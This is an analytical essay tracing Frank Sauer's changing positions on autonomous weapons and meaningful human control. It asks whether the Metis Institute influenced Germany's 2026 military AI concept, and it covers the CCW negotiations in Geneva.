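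In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (published online in May 2020, often dated 2021), Rosert and Sauer looked for a better strategy for the campaign against autonomous weapons by comparing it with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Those campaigns had simple messages, that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. "Killer robots" is also catchy, but it makes the problem sound like science fiction. The campaign against autonomous weapons also lacked photographs of typical injuries and an influential government to lead it. Only 30 CCW members supported a ban, and Austria was the only one from the EU.

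Rosert and Sauer recommended requiring human control instead of banning a category of weapon, and using dignity instead of danger to civilians as the main argument. They also suggested that the CCW, which by custom decides by consensus, decide by majority vote. This could stop a single state from blocking a text, but Russia or the United States could still refuse to join, as both did with the mine ban.

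A weakness of the comparison is that both completed campaigns succeeded. Without a failed one, it is hard to know which choices led to success, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they can't rank the factors. Still, their criticism of the campaign deserves attention because it comes from inside the movement.

Docherty (2018), writing for Human Rights Watch, regards a requirement of meaningful human control as effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack it. Sauer also called them two sides of the same coin in 2016, but by 2021 he thought the difference in approach mattered. I think he was right about the negotiations, because a ban invites states to argue about which weapons belong on the list, whereas a requirement directs them to what a person must know and do. States can still argue about what "meaningful" means.

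### From a ban to a better mine

In 2016 Sauer called a comprehensive, verifiable ban the most prudent outcome, with a possible exception for missile defence. In 2017 he and Altmann wanted a "bright red line". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, was written for a Heinrich Böll Foundation task force that advocated a global ban and had Sauer as its scientific coordinator. His working paper for BAKS that year already combined the functional view with a call for a ban. He then gradually moved from calling for a ban to calling for a duty of human control.

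In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, Sauer (2024) goes further and defends an AI weapon that would select and attack crewed vehicles by itself. After Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive, NATO countries near Russia became interested in anti-tank mines again. Sauer discusses the PARM, a German Cold War mine that stands beside a road and fires into a tank's side. A thin fibre-optic cable across the road triggers it. A car can cross the cable safely, but a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set the mine off.

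Sauer imagines a new version of the mine that also checks whether the vehicle looks, sounds and gives off heat like a Russian T-72 tank. Soldiers could switch it off remotely. He thinks the new mine allows more meaningful human control because soldiers could predict and stop it more easily than the old one, and so could better answer for the result. Since the old mine is already legal, he sees no good reason to prefer it to the new one.

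The comparison is persuasive, but Sauer leaves several problems open. Someone must decide whether to accept one false alarm in a million or only one in ten million. An enemy might fool the sensors. If the radio link fails, the mine may have to disable itself. Ukraine also uses T-72s, so recognising the model wouldn't be enough to identify whose tank it was.

The mine also creates a problem for the dignity argument. A T-72 has a crew, and the mine would kill them without a person deciding on that attack. Sauer acknowledges that he has argued against letting machines make such decisions, but notes that armies already accept this with anti-tank mines. An accepted practice can still violate dignity, so this doesn't answer the objection. He could reply that a mine stays where soldiers put it and attacks only an obviously military object. That would distinguish it from the loitering munition, but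 the mine would still conflict with the 2019 claim that people must always decide.

A footnote in the 2018 BAKS paper had already mentioned possible exceptions for certain sea mines. By 2024 Sauer considered a blanket ban "impossible" because autonomy can be part of so many weapons. He still wanted a binding treaty and human control, and still accepted autonomous missile defence. He presents anti-tank mines as a niche, so the article does not endorse autonomous weapons in general.

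### Prohibitions or existing law?

Other critics still want prohibitions. GIGA expects fully autonomous weapons to widen the accountability gap that drones have already exposed, while Sauer thinks good design can narrow it for at least some weapons. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, the organisation that introduced the term "meaningful human control", reports that the ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. ICRC (2026) again calls for binding prohibitions and restrictions, and warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and what they attack with them.

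Sauer's position is closer to this than his rejection of a blanket ban suggests. The mine in his example might pass the ICRC's test, depending on whether an attack on a crewed tank counts as targeting people. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* also supports combining the two approaches. It recommends precise prohibitions on handing over target selection and engagement to machines without meaningful human control, rather than bans on broad categories of weapons.

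Russia took the opposite view in 2019, when it told the CCW that states need only apply existing law faithfully. The United States also preferred to explore lawful uses of autonomy. This position is strongest on civilian harm, which the laws of war already cover. Those laws do little to prevent accidental escalation, because two swarms could start a war while attacking only lawful targets. If states won't agree on a treaty for now, Sauer wants them at least to develop best practices from specific cases such as the anti-tank mine.

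## Has the institute influenced German and European policy?

No public document proves that the Metis Institute has changed German or European policy on weapons. The strongest evidence of influence is K-9000/102, the defence ministry's 2026 AI concept, which resembles what Frank Sauer proposed under his own name three years earlier. But the ministry could have found the same ideas elsewhere, and its concept uses a kind of definition that he had rejected.

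Evidence of influence could include a citation of the institute in an official text, testimony by its staff to a parliamentary committee, or a ministry acting on work it commissioned from the institute. An idea that appeared first in the institute's work and later in an official text would also be evidence, but the weakest kind, because officials and researchers often get ideas from the same third source.

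Commissioned work is the easiest evidence of influence to find. The 2025 climate risk estimate for the BMVg and the Foreign Office shows that ministries want the staff's expertise, but not how they used it. The BMVg also asked the two Bundeswehr universities, in Hamburg and Munich, for a study on AI, published as *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026). Two Fraunhofer research institutes, the IT company BWI and the ministry also worked on it. The Munich university is far larger than Metis, so its name on the cover isn't evidence that Metis took part.

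A lack of public traces doesn't prove a lack of influence either, because much of the institute's advice may never leave the ministry.

### Armed drones

Germany argued for about a decade over whether to arm its drones, and Sauer joined the debate early. The Metis Institute lists a 2013 newspaper article by him on a coming "drone economy" and a 2014 journal article on the German debate, "Einstiegsdrohnen". That title, a pun on the German for "gateway drug", suggests he was worried about what armed drones might lead to. Both articles predate the Metis Studies.

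In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, refused to approve armed drones, which postponed the decision. Two months earlier, parliament's own technology assessment office had published a report on the related question of autonomous weapons, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl, 2020).

While the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats were negotiating a coalition after the 2021 election, AI and computing researchers urged them to stop the arming of drones and outlaw autonomous weapons, in a letter reprinted as FIfF's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen*. The coalition agreed to armed drones anyway. In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliamentary committees approved missiles for the Heron TP drones that Germany leases from Israel.

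The new coalition and the war probably explain this approval better than an article from 2014. Crediting Sauer or Carlo Masala with it would require evidence that they changed the minds of members of parliament.

### The Future Combat Air System

Germany, France and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a combat aircraft linked to uncrewed systems. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) pointed out that the stalled talks on autonomous weapons affected FCAS too. Most states agreed that people must keep a decisive role in killing, but not on what this requires in practice. Engineers need an answer before they decide what the aircraft's software may do by itself.

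In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a defence research institute, set up an expert commission on the responsible use of technology in FCAS, and Sauer was a member. This gave him more direct access to the people planning a weapon than a published article would have. But companies may set up such a commission to reassure the public as well as to get advice.

The forum's website also hosts Hansen and Sauer's article *Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2019), which concludes that the American strategy on weapon autonomy brings no gain in security in the medium and long term. Its presence there doesn't show that an engineer changed anything because of it. To show that, someone would have to trace a particular requirement, such as a display that gives the crew time to reject a target, back to the commission, but detailed requirements for combat aircraft are usually secret.

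The commission had apparently not settled the matter. Writing in 2023, Sauer still gave FCAS as an example of a project held back by Germany's failure to say how it would use weapon autonomy.

### The call for a German directive

Sauer had asked in several Metis Studies for an official document on weapon autonomy. In 2022 he and Vanessa Vohs called for a national directive in a series of comments on Germany's planned national security strategy. Sauer gives the fullest version of the argument in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung in 2023.

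Sauer thought Germany should first write its own rules and then use them to argue credibly for an international agreement. He saw no point in waiting for the United Nations. A Pentagon directive had been in place since 2012, and France had adopted the report of a defence ministry ethics committee as its guideline. Germany had a few sentences in three successive coalition agreements and some scattered papers, including one from the army's development office that he considered out of date.

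He argued that the rules would be easy to write because specialists already agreed to focus on what people must still decide. He concluded that Germany should require meaningful human control and give up weapons that can't ensure it, along with weapons that target only people, for instance by recognising faces, body heat or the way someone walks.

Sauer also claimed that such rules would bring no military disadvantage. He reasoned that the Bundeswehr didn't want autonomous weapons that hunt people, and that it could use all the others against military targets as long as people kept control. This is a little too optimistic, because jamming can cut the link between a loitering munition and the person who must approve its strike.

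### What the ministry adopted

K-9000/102 took effect on 9 April 2026. The public version, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), covers human control over weapons in Section 3.3.5, which is about a page long. The document is mostly about other matters, including staff training, data protection and software testing.

| Question | Sauer, 2023 | BMVg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person take part in every attack? | No. A frigate may defend itself automatically, but infantry with a loitering munition in a city must choose the target. | No. People take part whenever possible, but less may be enough in the air or at sea than in a city. |
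| What must people be able to do? | Understand the situation, foresee the weapon's effects, step in at any time and answer for the result. | Understand the weapon, monitor its reliability, set its target types, area and mission time, and answer for the result. |
| What about weapons that target only people? | Germany should give them up. | Section 3.3.5 contains no ban. |
| How should Germany define LAWS? | It doesn't need to. Lists of features don't work in practice. | By a list of features, including lethality and learning. |
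| What about practical instructions? | Each kind of unit needs its own procedures. | The ministry expects to derive further rules from the concept. |

The ministry's position matches Sauer's most closely on what control means. The ministry states that human control is not the same as human interaction, and Sauer had written that it should not be confused with remote control. Both contrast the open sea with a city. The ministry's position also matches the institute's own work. Sauer and Julian Werner complained in their 2024 Metis Study that people discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, and the ministry now complains that the public often wrongly equates the two.

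These similarities are weaker evidence of Metis's influence than they look, because by Sauer's own account specialists already agreed on the basic ideas in 2023, so the ministry could have learned them from many people. The ministry's concept presents its criteria for human control as a joint German and French position, and cites the Paris Declaration, a 2025 political statement on keeping control of AI-enabled weapons. For research on AI ethics and on how foreign armed forces use AI, it refers readers to two groups at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg. The official who approved the concept heads the department for innovation and cyber, whereas Metis advises the Policy Department.

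The list in section 3.3.5 also omits the ability to stop an attack, which is important to Sauer. Suppose an operator limits a drone to attacking military trucks within an area of five square kilometres for the next half hour. If a school bus stops beside one of the trucks, the list does not require that anyone be able to call the drone back. The ministry presents the list as incomplete, so a later rule could add this requirement.

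### A very narrow definition

The BMVg agreed its definition of LAWS with the Foreign Office. To qualify as LAWS, a weapon must be designed primarily to use lethal force exclusively against people. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

Hardly any weapon would meet this definition of LAWS, so Germany could support a worldwide ban on them and give up almost nothing. A drone that hunts tanks by itself doesn't count because it targets vehicles, and one that hunts people doesn't count unless it learns from experience. Even a drone that does learn might fall outside the definition if a soldier has limited it to one street, since that is a form of human influence.

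In 2023 Sauer had named lethality and the abilities to decide and learn as examples of criteria that nobody could apply in practice. If he had decided the concept's contents, it would probably not include this definition. But the definition does less harm inside the Bundeswehr than it might in a treaty, because the ministry requires human control over all weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they count as LAWS.

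### Why Sauer welcomed new rules

In July 2026 Sauer published an article whose title the Metis Institute translates as "Finally: Proper Rules for Dealing with Weapon Autonomy". A day later he and Vohs published "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy" in the magazine *Internationale Politik*.

The titles don't identify the rules. They may refer to K-9000/102, but the ministry could also have issued separate guidelines on weapons. Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, mentions several new concept papers, and a research paper for a member of parliament has a section on "guidelines of the BMVg".

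Sauer probably welcomed the rules because he thought they met at least part of his demand. The German title calls them *zeitgemäß*, or up to date, the word he had used in 2023 for the strategy that Germany lacked. "Bye bye, human in the loop" also fits his view that a person need not approve every shot. But he had been asking for rules since 2018 and would probably have welcomed them whoever wrote them.

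### The critics

The sharpest public criticism came from Eckert (2026) in the Correctiv article *Autonome Waffen*. He asked the ministry when a weapon could act without further human interaction, and it gave two examples. A ship's defence system may fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself once a person has released it. A weapon might also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions to help rescue isolated soldiers.

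The ship is similar to Sauer's frigate, although attack boats can have crews. The suppressive fire goes further, because enemy positions usually have people in them and civilians may be nearby. Sauer's human dignity objection makes an exception for self-defence, which might cover a rescue. But he had also wanted a person to trigger every shell that a tank fires in a city, so his approval in July doesn't show that he would accept this example.

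Eckert contrasts the new wording with a 2020 government answer to parliament, which required that a person make the decision to use lethal force and remain responsible for it. He concludes that a weapon may now act alone as long as someone is involved somewhere in the chain. That is too harsh, because the ministry expects people to set the target types, area and duration. But he is right that the ministry leaves the crucial point open. Its spokeswoman told him that people still decide on the use of force, but she would not name the steps in an attack that a person must always take. The Bundeswehr (2026) tells the public that people will continue to make the important decisions, but doesn't specify which ones those are.

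Lawyers have raised the same problem. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, Marxsen (2026) argues that human control still needs to be defined more precisely, and that Germany should therefore press hard for international rules.

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), which parliament's research service completed on 6 November, addresses a member's question about when a person's part in the decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Its criteria include understanding the system, being able to predict what it will do and having an effective way to intervene. It treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases. A lost link is a good test of section 3.3.5, because a person may have set every limit in advance and still be unable to stop the weapon.

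### Europe and the Geneva talks

Sauer called on Europe in 2018 to take the lead in banning autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act doesn't ban them, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The BMVg tells its staff always to check whether they can use the exemption, since the law's documentation and transparency requirements could slow the build-up of the forces.

In the CCW, Germany and France want all member states to commit to criteria for human control like those in section 3.3.5. According to Eckert, Germany also argued in Geneva that permanent direct control by a person is unnecessary, which fits Sauer's position on the frigate. But in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, written for a circle of Social Democrats, Fersen (2026) wants every step of military force to remain under human control and accuses Germany of keeping its options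 open.

The CCW's expert group agreed on a non-binding text in early September, after the United States and Russia had pushed through the night for softer wording. The review conference in November was then supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a clear majority at first backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft only provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and an hour and a half later the draft no longer included the word "negotiate" or the prohibitions and restrictions.

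The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding. The talks will continue for two more years, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) also describes the result as a minimal consensus.

Sauer had predicted in 2023 that the CCW would not agree on rules supported by the major powers. The states also kept the consensus rule, which he and Elvira Rosert had wanted to replace with majority voting. Germany has now at least partly taken the first of the two steps he proposed by writing down its own criteria for human control. The second step was to win over other countries, but the states that most needed persuading refused in Geneva.
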